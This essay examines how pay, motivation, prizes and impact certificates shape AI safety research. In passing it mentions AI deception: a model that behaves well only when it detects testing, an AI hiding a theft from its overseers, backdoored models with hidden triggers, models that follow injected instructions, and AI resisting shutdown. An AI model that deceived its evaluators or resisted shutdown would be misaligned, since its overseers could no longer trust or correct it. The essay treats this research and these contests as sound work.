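Rewards other than bonuses can also distort how people divide their effort. *For love or money?*, by Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy, reports a field experiment in which employers secretly measured parts of the work that workers believed were unobservable. Workers who received a non-monetary gift put more effort into what they knew the employer could observe and less into the rest. A research institute that gave its staff a warm atmosphere and generous benefits but noticed only their publications might get the same result.

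In the model, an employer does better to give one person the easily measured tasks, with a strong bonus, and another the hard-to-measure tasks, with little or no bonus, than to give both the same mixture. An AI safety funder could pay an engineer for improving the benchmark score and pay a separate evaluator a fixed salary to find out whether the improvement is real. The employer should also restrict outside work most tightly for people whose main output is hard to measure. An evaluator on a fixed salary who can earn $300 an hour from consulting has a financial reason to finish her evaluations early.

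This division of labour works well when one person can check another's work. It is harder in theoretical research, where someone may spend months testing and rejecting her own ideas before a colleague has anything to read. A bonus for finished theories would encourage her to reject fewer ideas.

### Who applies when the pay is better

Higher pay can attract more able applicants who are just as committed to public service, though some employers fear it will attract people who care only about money. A Mexican government programme tested the effect of pay in 2011, when it recruited community development agents for poor municipalities. It advertised the jobs at 106 sites and randomly offered 5,000 pesos a month at some and 3,750 at the others. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found that the higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests,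 had earned more in their previous jobs and, according to a questionnaire, were at least as inclined towards public service. People were also more likely to accept the better-paid jobs, and the estimates imply that a 10 per cent rise in wages would increase the supply of willing recruits by about 20 per cent.

The Mexican results describe only applicants, and people can easily give flattering answers to a questionnaire about their motives. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits into the job. When Zambia created a new post for community health workers, recruitment posters in half of 48 districts stressed career advancement, and those in the other half stressed service to the community. Everyone hired then worked under the same conditions for the same pay, so any later difference between the two groups came from who had applied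 and been chosen.

The career posters attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but these were mainly the less able ones, and the selection panels turned them down. Those hired were more talented than the recruits from the other districts and cared just as much about the community. They made 29 per cent more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 per cent relative to areas where the posters had stressed service.

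This is good evidence that ambition and concern for others can go together, but the selection panels were important. They could judge ability from exam results and interviews, and supervisors could later count visits. A safety institute can test whether an applicant writes good code, but will find it harder to tell whether she would report a result that embarrassed her employer. The Mexican wage was also only a third higher at the better-paid sites, which is like offering $220,000 instead of $165,000 for a research job. A chance of $50 million is a much larger incentive and might attract quite different people.

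Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) studied biologists with doctorates, whose training and careers are closer to those of AI researchers. Comparing wages across different scientists is misleading, because the best ones can demand both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore compared several job offers made to the same person. Offers that let scientists publish and pursue their own research tended to pay less, with salaries roughly a quarter lower for jobs that allowed publishing.

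Scientists may accept part of that discount as an investment, because publishing makes them known to future employers and so could raise their pay later. A discount of a quarter is also small compared with some pay gaps in AI. If a company offers an engineer $250,000 to do capabilities work, a discount of that size would mean she accepts about $190,000 to do open research elsewhere, but it would not explain why anyone takes a safety grant worth $90,000.

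### Other reasons to work on safety

No good survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of AI safety researchers why they took or left their jobs. Public resignations provide some evidence. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had become less of a priority than new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Miles Brundage, who left the company that October, wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. But people who leave for a higher salary have little reason to announce it, so public statements probably overrepresent people with principled objections.

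Concern about catastrophe is the motive most specific to the field, and self-preservation explains little of it. The researcher with the $90,000 grant might see a 5 per cent chance that her project will succeed, and believe success would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI disaster by 5 percentage points. Those estimates are very generous for one person's work, but they improve her own chance of survival by only 0.25 percentage points. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, that is worth $25,000, less than two months of the pay she gave up.

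Across eight billion people, the same improvement would save 20 million lives on average, so anyone who cares even slightly about strangers has a strong reason to do the work. But few people feel that 20 million deaths are 20 million times worse than one, and it is hard to stay motivated by a disaster that one will probably never see happen or see prevented.

Curiosity gives quicker rewards. Working out how a neural network does arithmetic is an absorbing puzzle whether or not it makes anyone safer. A curious researcher will stay with a hard problem for years without a bonus, but may choose the most interesting problem over the most useful one. The experiments on crowding out apply most directly to researchers like her, since they used tasks that people already enjoyed.

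Researchers also want the respect of their peers, which is part of a prize's appeal. In capabilities work, respect tends to follow real achievement because others can test whether a model has improved. It is harder to test whether a safety method will still work on much more powerful models, so respect may go to work that only looks important. The desire for respect, like a bonus for benchmark gains, can draw effort away from checking whether methods work. It can also encourage researchers to describe capabilities work as safety work, and to believe the description.

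A sense of belonging helps people persist. Much of the field shares offices, training programmes and online forums, where a newcomer can find friends who take her worries seriously. These friendships also make it riskier to disagree, because a researcher who decides that a popular approach is useless may lose friends as well as colleagues. Better pay would not remove that risk, though a job outside the group might.

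Freedom to choose problems is easier for a funder to provide. A three-year grant with no required topic costs no more than one with quarterly targets, and the biologists in Stern's study gave up a large part of their salaries for similar freedom. But this freedom is most valuable to people who already have good judgement, and a funder may not know who they are. It may be wiser to offer it to researchers who have done some supervised work than to every applicant.

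### What sacrifice costs

Many people accept less money to work on safety, but a funder who keeps pay low to test applicants' commitment will also select for people with more financial security. Two equally committed graduates might be offered the same $50,000 fellowship in an expensive city. One has no debt and can borrow from her parents. The other owes $80,000 and sends money to his family. If she accepts and he declines because of their finances, the funder would be wrong to conclude that she is more committed.

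Insecurity has the same effect even when the pay is good. A researcher who spends $8,000 a month and waits three months between grants needs $24,000 in savings, and more if the next application is rejected. People with children, or with visas that depend on having a job, are least able to take this risk. Savings also make it easier to object, because a researcher who can live for a year without a salary is freer to resign over a dangerous release than one who needs next month's pay.

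Devotion can also make people easier to exploit. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Bunderson and Thompson interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Those who felt a calling found more meaning in their work but were also more willing to give up pay, personal time and comfort for it. The animals depend on keepers every day, so refusing an extra shift can feel like a moral failure.

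AI safety researchers can face a stronger version of this pressure. Someone who believes that a catastrophe may be only a few years away can always find a reason to work through weekends and holidays, because the world never becomes clearly safe enough to justify time off. This could well lead to burnout, though there is little good evidence on how common burnout is in the field. A higher salary would pay for childcare and remove some worries about money, but it would not shorten the working week. To shorten it, an institute needs enough staff to cover absences and managers who take holidays themselves.

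## Prizes and promises to buy results

A prize is a form of pull funding, so entrants bear the cost of failure but can choose their own methods.

### When a prize beats a grant

In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Oscar Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, when a solution is easy to check, and when publicity attracts more effort than the money alone would. A mathematical proof, for example, can take decades to find and far less time to check, but deciding whether a policy proposal is good may be harder than thinking of it. If a funder knows who is likely to succeed, a grant to that team is simpler and cheaper, because the team won't ask for extra money to cover the risk of failing. But applicants often know things about their own ideas that they can't prove to a grantmaker, and a prize lets them act on their own judgement.

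"Solving alignment" is a poor subject for a prize by these standards, because success would be hard to check. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. Some conditions favour a prize: nobody knows which approach will succeed, and publicity could attract mathematicians and computer scientists who have never worked on the problem. However, only a few companies can test ideas on the most capable models. Suppose a team submits a training method, and a model trained with it behaves well in every test for a year. The method may work, but the model may instead have learned to behave well only when it detects a test, or the method may fail on a more capable model two years later. A mistaken award could do more harm than wasting the prize money, because a company could cite it as evidence that a dangerous model was safe.

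Finding a hidden trigger in a deliberately altered model is much easier to judge. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to do this, using a model anyone could download and examine. The organisers know the trigger, so they can check an answer at once. Many people can try, so the winner is hard to predict, and a puzzle with a secret answer is easy to publicise. It is harder for the organisers to tell whether the winner's method would work on other models, since a contestant might guess the trigger or exploit a quirk in how they planted it. A funder who wanted a general method could ask entrants for software and run it on twenty altered models the entrants had never seen.

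Delaney thinks the most promising subject is hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for equipment that would let a data centre run existing models (inference) but not train new ones. A funder can state in advance what the equipment must do, what it may cost and how much it may slow down permitted work, and engineers can measure all of these. Security is harder to measure, because a device that resists attack for six months may fail in the seventh. The funder could therefore offer money for breaking the device as well as for building it.

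Delaney also suggests a contest in AI control, the effort to prevent harm even from a model that nobody trusts. Entrants would build a monitor from a weak model and try to catch malicious actions by a stronger one within a fixed computing budget.

Precise rules create the same danger as the benchmark bonus, because entrants will work on whatever the rules measure. A panel of experts can look beyond the rules, but entrants may then write what they think the panel wants to read. Prizes also discourage sharing, since a team that publishes a failed experiment saves its rivals from repeating it. To counter this, Delaney proposes smaller interim prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish them.

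### How large a prize must be

Suppose a team would have to spend $200,000 to enter a contest and has a 10 per cent chance of winning. To break even on average, it needs a prize of at least:

$200,000 / 0.10 = $2 million

A funder could instead give $200,000 each to ten equally promising teams, which would also cost $2 million. The prize would cost the same if one of the teams succeeded and nothing if they all failed, and the funder wouldn't have to pick the teams.

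Most people would refuse a gamble that only breaks even. Economists often represent this by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. For a team with savings *W*, costs *C* and a chance *p* of winning, the smallest acceptable prize is then:

*P* = (*W* − *C*) × [(*W* / (*W* − *C*))<sup>1/*p*</sup> − 1]

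| Team's savings | Smallest acceptable prize, for costs of $200,000 and a 10 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.2 million |
| $2 million | $3.4 million |
| $1 million | $6.7 million |
| $400,000 | $205 million |

The last figure is not a sensible prize to offer, so people who would have to risk half their savings on a one-in-ten chance of winning will stay out of almost any contest, however good their idea is.

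A team without savings needs an investor. With a $2 million prize, an investor who put up the $200,000 and only wanted to break even would have to take all the winnings. For the team to keep half, the prize must be $4 million, or about $6.9 million if the contest lasts three years and the investor wants a return of 20 per cent a year.

Rival entrants raise the figure again. If they cut the team's chance of winning to 5 per cent, the simple break-even prize doubles to $4 million. A larger prize also attracts more rivals, so part of the increase pays for more teams to run the same experiments. Doubts about payment raise the figure too. If a team sees a one-in-five risk that the judges will wrongly reject a winning entry or that the funder will run out of money, it needs $2.5 million instead of $2 million.

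Combining grants with a prize solves part of the problem. If the funder gives each of ten teams $150,000 towards its costs, each team risks only $50,000 and can break even on a prize of $500,000. The funder's total is still $2 million, and teams with little money can enter. But the funder has to choose the ten teams after all, and it loses $1.5 million if none of them succeeds.

### What AI safety prizes have achieved

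Most prizes for AI safety work have been far smaller than these sums.

| Contest | Offered | Paid | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | at least $35,000 over four rounds | $60,000 | about 100 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022 | $5,000–50,000 per winning proposal | $274,000 | 197 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | up to $250,000 | about $55,000 | over 80 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | up to $100,000 per entry | about $66,000 | 118 |
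| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $25,000–50,000 per winning essay | $225,000 | 135 |

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported that the first round drew more than 40 entries in two months, and they tripled the planned awards to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 for a post on how a measure can stop tracking the goal behind it. He had left the post about one-fifth written for months and said he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He and another researcher soon developed it into a paper.

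Interest then fell. The second round received 37 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted only 12 participants in the third, so they allowed more time for the fourth but limited each person to one entry. The fourth round received 10 entries, and they ended the prize. The amounts in the four announcements add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's summary of the prize gives a total of $50,000.

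Money does not explain the decline, because the average paid per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. In the discussion below Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), one of the organisers said nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, but offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He thought the prize needed more prestige, which it lost as fewer people entered. Someone who worked on LessWrong had stayed out because he expected a winning entry to take about a month, which is a long time to work for an average return of $2,000.

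The same discussion also covered whether the prize paid for work that would have happened anyway. One participant found no winner among the 16 awards with a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner replied that he had developed his third-round entry in his spare time, while doing coursework and research on molecule design. CHAI (2019), a research centre where he had been an intern, announced that he won again in the fourth round. But he had begun the project for his application to CHAI, so the prize was not his only motive. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round, thought that without the prize she would have written her research agenda much later or not at all.

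Christiano didn't want to restrict the prize to work that it had caused. Readers of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (2018) objected to a top award for a 67-page paper that was already under way. He answered that such a restriction would save him money but do little for his larger aim, a world where people who do good alignment work are well funded. It would also encourage every winner to claim that the prize had caused their work, which judges can rarely check.

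In 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center ran a contest on a narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the centre's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief steals it after placing a picture of it in front of the camera. An AI trained on people's answers might learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe, and so say the diamond is safe even if it knows about the theft. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the centre asked for training strategies that survived every counterexample it had listed.

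This rule made judging easier, because one known counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. But a proposal could win just by forcing the centre to think of a new counterexample, and the centre found one for each main family of proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reported that most entries explored approaches the centre had already considered, and that it had underestimated how often entrants would reach the same ideas. The centre also admitted that many of its judgements were fuzzy and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

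The contest recruited people more successfully than it solved the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the centre's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that its main purpose was to find researchers the centre might hire. One newcomer who came to Berkeley to work on ELK later became a research resident at Anthropic. The centre paid $70,000 before the final deadline, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one winner wrote that the award made them want to try harder, while another reader hesitated to start because the centre had said it might close the contest early.

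The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, models had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and larger models were more likely to write the familiar "fonder". Judges could check whether larger models did worse by running models of different sizes and plotting their scores, but they still had to decide whether a task mattered. According to *Inverse scaling prize second round winners*, they gave 11 third prizes and withheld the $100,000 grand prize because they had found no robust, major problem of long-term importance. The FTX Future Fund had promised the prize money before the fund collapsed, and Open Philanthropy replaced that money with a grant of $49,500.

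*Inverse Scaling* uses all 11 winning datasets and identifies four possible causes of the pattern, including a preference for memorised phrases over instructions. Many of the trends did not last. Google's PaLM model reversed most of them, though it often did little better than guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored almost 100 per cent on one winning task. The contest still provided an early measurement of prompt injection, in which a user inserts instructions into text that a model is only supposed to process. Larger models were more likely to follow the inserted instructions.

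AI Alignment Awards mainly sought people who had never done alignment research. It asked for ideas on two problems, AI systems that learn the wrong goal and AI systems that resist being switched off. Elliott Thornley won the largest award, $16,000, for two theorems about the second problem and a proposed way round them. Other awards recognised understanding more than solutions. In *Winners of AI alignment awards research contest*, a judge comments that an $11,000 winner's proposal was not particularly promising, although the author had grasped one part of the problem unusually well. A $6,000 award went to a paper on using language models to write safety tests, but its lead author received none of the money because he had advised the contest.

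Through the AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy paid for essays that might change its own views on AI risk. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists six winning entries. One of the two $50,000 prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A funder can judge better than anyone whether an essay changed its mind, but a persuasive essay may still be wrong.

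The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench contest, which closed in 2025, offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new benchmarks of AI risk, $250,000 in total. In 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund offered $75,000 in prizes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered much more for inspections between companies.

Contests in capabilities work have attracted far more people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to a contest in which software solves visual puzzles. A computer scores each entry, so teams can improve their programs and try again. The organisers also ran a prize for papers, which need human judges, and received 90 submissions. Automatic scoring probably explains part of the gap, though writing a paper takes a different kind of effort, and the puzzle contest was already well known.

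The five contests in the table paid about $680,000 in total, roughly 0.1 per cent of what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025 alone. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a $10 million prize.

### Billion-dollar prizes

Delaney argues that prizes suit newly rich founders and employees of AI companies. They may expect their shares to rise quickly, so they would rather pay in a few years than now. A donor who expects to double her money could keep $1 million invested and offer a $2 million prize. More capable AI systems may also help judge entries by then, which would save experts' time. Researchers who worry about accepting money from AI companies' staff may worry less if independent judges award it under clear rules.

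A reader of Delaney's essay pointed out a flaw in the investment argument. If entrants can also double their money, $2 million later is worth only $1 million to them today. The donor gains from waiting only if she expects higher returns than the entrants do. Researchers without savings may need money so badly that they would prefer a $500,000 grant now. AI judges are also least useful for the largest question, whether AI systems are trustworthy, because human judges who can't answer it themselves have no good reason to trust an AI system's verdict.

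Delaney considers a grand prize for solving alignment, perhaps worth billions of dollars. A diverse panel of safety researchers would have to agree, with a high degree of certainty, that someone had done it. This avoids the need for a technical definition of success, but the panel would still have to verify the solution. If the panel demanded near-certainty, it might never award the prize, and potential entrants would consider that when deciding whether to try. Delaney doesn't think one prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come from many smaller improvements.

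In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated how much work a $1 billion prize for AI alignment might attract. It compared the idea with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. From an existing estimate that people had spent a million hours on one of these problems, it assumed seven million hours for all seven. It guessed that an alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, at a cost of about $5,700 an hour. If a $100 million prize attracted the same amount of work, the cost would fall to about $570 an hour.

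These figures are very weak evidence. The author spent about 16 hours on the whole study and later doubted the comparison. Mathematicians had also worked on some of the problems for more than a century before the prizes existed, and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, refused his $1 million. Cost per hour may also be the wrong measure, since the funder keeps the $1 billion if nobody wins. If someone wins and the judges are right, the result could easily be worth $1 billion.

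The study's more useful conclusion is that organisers should find a suitable question before raising the money. It proposed launching a prize only if nearly all alignment researchers accepted the question, outside researchers found it attractive, and a sceptic had looked for faults in it. A badly chosen question could send hundreds of people in the wrong direction, make the field look frivolous or encourage dangerous capabilities work. Rethink Priorities also reported advice to run several $10 million contests instead of one for $100 million, because mathematicians, philosophers and engineers respond to different problems.

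### Promising to buy a product

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it. It goes further than a prize because the developer has to manufacture the product as well as invent it. Delaney suggests using one for the inference-only equipment. A funder could promise to buy 10,000 devices at $5,000 each, or $50 million in all, if they met its standards for cost, speed and security. A laboratory with one fragile prototype would get nothing until it could produce devices that worked in real data centres.

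The best-known commitment of this kind was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 for the rest. Within about ten years, more than 150 million children in poorer countries had received the vaccine.

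This success is better evidence that a promise to buy can increase production than that it can lead to a new invention. Companies already had pneumococcal vaccines on sale in rich countries or late in development, so the main task was to build factories and supply poor countries at a price they could afford. Chip verification is at an earlier stage. Vaccine makers also knew that children would still need the vaccine ten years later, whereas a new kind of chip could make a verification device obsolete before its maker had recovered its costs. The $50 million would be wasted if data centres refused to install the devices, so a funder would need agreements with data centre owners as well as a manufacturer.

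Alignment research usually yields no product to count. A funder could promise to buy 1,000 hours of testing from whoever built a reliable test for hidden goals, but would first have to know that the test was reliable.

### Finding entrants and giving them prestige

Some close observers of AI safety contests think organisers worry too much about the size of the prize. One person who replied to Delaney argued that organisers need to seek out good entrants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. The same person thought Open Philanthropy's essay prizes had produced less than the book review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, which finds excellent writers with much smaller prizes. The Center for AI Safety's experience supports the emphasis on entrants. Its contests attracted more people when the topic was already part of mainstream research, according to Rethink Priorities.

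Some historical evidence also suggests that honour can matter more than cash. The economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for farm machinery and other inventions between 1839 and 1939. The prizes brought more entrants to the society's shows and were followed by better patents in the same fields. Medals had a larger effect than money. For part of the period the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it is less likely that the society had chosen fields where invention was already increasing.

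A farm machine was easier to judge than an alignment theory is, because the society could test it in a field. Manufacturers could also use a medal to sell more machines. Safety researchers who publish their methods have nothing to sell, though an award might help them get a job or a grant. Prizes in other fields have a mixed record. Rethink Priorities cites the historian Zorina Khan, who found that many famous prizes were less successful than people commonly believe.

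An annual honour for safety work, like a Nobel Prize, would use prestige more directly. A respected panel would choose the best technical research, policy work and field-building, without having to define a solution in advance. The award would show outsiders which work experts admired, and could help foreign researchers who need evidence of their achievements for a visa. Prize money might help a new award attract attention, but the panel's reputation would matter more. Good judges would have to take time away from their own research.

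The panel might also honour work that looks impressive now and turns out to be useless. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed judging each year's work once a year for the next ten years. Each time, a new jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make the year being judged go well. Covering ten years of work would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion. A researcher whose method became important only after eight years could still win, but she would need another income until then.

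An honour also tends to go to people who already have jobs and grants. During the debate over the end of the AI Alignment Prize, one participant suggested separating recognition from funding. A prestigious award would recognise the best work, whoever had paid for it. A separate fund would pay for any entry above a certain standard as soon as it arrived, minus any salary or grants the researcher had already received for the work. Under that rule, an unpaid student would receive much more than a salaried researcher for an equally good paper, and might be able to afford to write another.

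## Impact certificates and payment after the fact

When a fund pays only for finished papers, an unpaid student has to cover her own rent while she writes. Investors might cover it in exchange for an impact certificate, a tradable claim on whatever a later funder pays for the good her project has done. The certificate resembles a share in a prize, except that nobody has to set the target in advance and the holder can sell the claim before the judging.

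Paul Christiano, who also paid for the AI Alignment Prize, and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argued for certificates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed funding public goods retroactively. The two ideas complement each other, because a certificate records who should share a payment and a retroactive funder supplies the money. Manifund knew of a few small experiments with retroactive funding, but of no notable market in certificates before its own.

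### From sale to payout

Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes a market in which a founder posts a proposal and the minimum funding she needs. Investors then bid, each naming a sum and a value for the whole certificate. If she needs $5,000, one investor might bid $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, another $3,000 at $8,000, and a third $2,000 at $6,000. Together they have offered $6,000, enough to buy the entire certificate at the lowest of their valuations, so all three buy at that price. If the bids had totaled less than $5,000, the investors would have kept their money and the project would have received nothing.

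The founder then does the work, and investors can trade their shares as news of it arrives. At the end a funder looks at the result and offers to buy the certificate. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has paid for several trials of the idea, calls this buyer the "final oracular funder" in *Impact Markets*. The holders, including the founder if she kept part of the certificate, divide the money according to their shares.

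If a team sells 40 per cent of its certificate for $20,000 and a funder later pays $100,000 for the whole certificate, the investors receive $40,000 and the team $60,000. But if only one project in three succeeds and the others earn nothing, investors who back three projects spend $60,000 and get back $40,000 on average. To break even, they would need either 60 per cent of each certificate for the same $20,000, or a payment of $150,000 for each success. If they kept a 40 per cent share and wanted a 20 per cent return for waiting a year, the payment would have to be $180,000.

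The funder also does badly in this example, because it pays $100,000 for a success that three grants of $20,000 would have produced for $60,000. Certificates become attractive when investors choose much better than the funder can. If only one in ten of the funder's own $20,000 grants succeeded, each success would cost it $200,000 on average, and it would gladly pay investors $100,000 per success if they chose successful projects two times in three.

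They can also save the funder time, since it only has to judge finished work. Alexander gives the examples of penicillin, which obviously worked, and flying cars, which obviously didn't. Few results in AI safety are as clear as penicillin within a year or two, so a funder who buys early still has to predict how useful the work will prove.

### What the result is worth

According to Manifund, the buyers in a 2024 round of impact certificates at Astral Codex Ten agreed to judge each finished project as if it were a grant application certain to succeed. A funder that would give $20,000 to a conference with an even chance of going well should therefore pay $40,000 once it has gone well.

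The payment under this rule depends on whose forecast is used. If a project costs $10,000, a funder who had given it a 1 per cent chance of success would owe $1 million, but an investor who had given it an even chance would have accepted $20,000. Paying whatever the result is worth avoids the forecast, but the funder can overpay for projects that were obviously good from the start. If a workshop costs $10,000 and is plainly worth $100,000, the funder could pay for it with a grant and have $90,000 left for other work. If an investor funds the workshop first, the funder may spend the full $100,000.

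Alexander reduced this danger in 2024 by giving ordinary grants first and offering investors only the proposals he had turned down. An investor could then profit only by seeing something Alexander had missed, but investors had to choose from a weaker set of projects.

### Projects that might do harm

An impact certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so its holders can profit from the good a project does without being charged for any harm. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) warned that investors might therefore back projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

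Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm. On average it does $50,000 of harm, so nobody should fund it. But its certificate will be worth either $100,000 or nothing, so investors can expect it to be worth $50,000 on average. If the work costs $30,000, they make an average profit of $20,000 by funding it.

In AI safety, such a project might be a study of how language models can break into computers, which would help both defenders and attackers. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially concerned about work on catastrophic risks, because it can spread dangerous information or intensify competition between developers. In a discussion of *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a supporter of certificates also worried that a market rewarding public goods would tend to reward faster AI progress before its harms appeared, because much capabilities work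 produces knowledge and software that anyone can use.

Ordinary grants carry some of the same danger, since a harmful project needs only one funder to support it, even if all the others would reject it. Certificates add to the danger because investors can profit from a lucky result even if every funder would have rejected the plan beforehand.

One remedy is for funders to pay no more than a project was worth in expectation before it began. The certificate in the example would then earn nothing, even after a good result. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that enough funders would follow this rule. It is simpler to buy whatever turned out well, and a good outcome makes the original plan look wiser than it was. A single buyer who ignores the rule can also keep the price up. If the chance of finding such a buyer is 20 per cent, the certificate is worth $10,000 on average. Investors would drop the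 $30,000 project but still fund a $5,000 project with the same risks. Funders who follow the rule would also have to estimate the original odds of every finished project, although certificates were supposed to spare them that forecasting.

Readers of the post suggested that investors deposit money and lose it if judges decided that the project had made things worse. A $50,000 deposit would be enough to make the example project unprofitable, and a $200,000 deposit would cover the whole harm. But large deposits also discourage good projects. If a $30,000 project has a nine-in-ten chance of doing $100,000 of good and a one-in-ten chance of doing $200,000 of harm, it is well worth funding, yet its investors would need $230,000 to cover both the project and the deposit.

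Insurance would tie up less money. In the original example, an insurer would charge at least $100,000, the average cost of the harm, and no investor would pay that for a certificate worth $50,000. Insurers would make the forecasts, and a trusted board would only have to measure harm that had already happened. For catastrophic risks, though, no insurer could pay the claim, and the cheapest policy would come from whoever underestimated the danger most. Investors would also have to buy the policy before the work began, when many founders haven't yet thought of selling certificates.

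| Rule for the $30,000 project | Average result for investors |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | gain of $20,000 |
| Funders pay only what the plan was worth, with a 20 per cent chance of a careless buyer | loss of $20,000 |
| $50,000 deposit | loss of $5,000 |
| $200,000 deposit, or insurance for the whole harm | loss of $80,000 |

The $80,000 loss is the right signal because it equals the project's average net harm of $50,000 plus its $30,000 cost.

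Short selling, which is how traders bet against overpriced shares, would not help. The certificate is worth $50,000 to someone who ignores the harm, so anyone who sells it short for less will lose money on average.

Organisers can also refuse risky projects. The wiki entry *impact market* quotes Alexander's promise to screen proposals for the 2024 round and to encourage buyers not to reward work that could have caused harm. He understood that certificates were especially dangerous for AI safety and for recruitment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that he had avoided both before, but the most profitable project in his first trial taught students about effective altruism. His screening in 2024 did not exclude all safety work either. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, a prediction market,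 lists the first year of a group called AI Safety Tokyo among the projects that raised enough money. Screening is probably the most practical safeguard for a small market, since a few people can read 50 proposals, but a large market would need as many grantmakers as an ordinary foundation.

A team building a market for impact certificates in 2022 replied to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt that prizes and ordinary financial markets already reward some harmful risks. They thought certificates were too useful to abandon, because a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed would have only a tenth as many to assess if it paid afterwards. The comparison with finance is fair, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested either. But courts and regulators can punish a company that harms people, and few research projects face anything similar. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also argued that funders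 should never pay retroactively for building these markets, because the builders would profit from a success and lose nothing if the market did harm.

### Two rounds at Astral Codex Ten

In 2023 Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold, where Manifund began, tested impact certificates on forecasting projects. They promised to spend at least $20,000, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered the median of their valuations. In *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, Alexander reported that only one project made its investors a profit at those prices. He and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which increased the total offered from $21,125 to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

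| Project | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| Research on forecasts of long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Max Morawski had expected about ten students at his classes in Maryland, but 60 came. He had sold his whole certificate for $300, so the investor received all of the $7,500 and Morawski received none of it, though Alexander offered to discuss repaying some of his other expenses. The classes were hard to value even once they were under way. Alexander roughly estimated the good that former students might later do at $100,000, but most judges chose values between $5,000 and $10,000.

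They disagreed far more about Devansh Mehta's attempt to build a certificate market for investigative journalism in India. The median recommendation was $1,000, but one judge recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others gave all 18 projects combined. Because the project was unfinished, the judges had to guess how it would turn out. Alexander therefore let the certificate holders choose between $1,000 immediately and a later payment of zero to $10,000.

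Investors also misjudged what the judges wanted. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidies for prediction markets on the website Polymarket, but the judges thought the subsidies added little to the many markets already there. About $7,400 of the money came from a relative of the founder, so it is weak evidence about how outside investors choose. Nobody backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He paid for it himself, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. In an ordinary grant round, he could have asked for just his costs.

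Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen doubted that investors, including himself, had been good at picking winners. He thought Alexander's earlier direct grants had gone to better projects, although those grants were larger and may have attracted more serious applicants.

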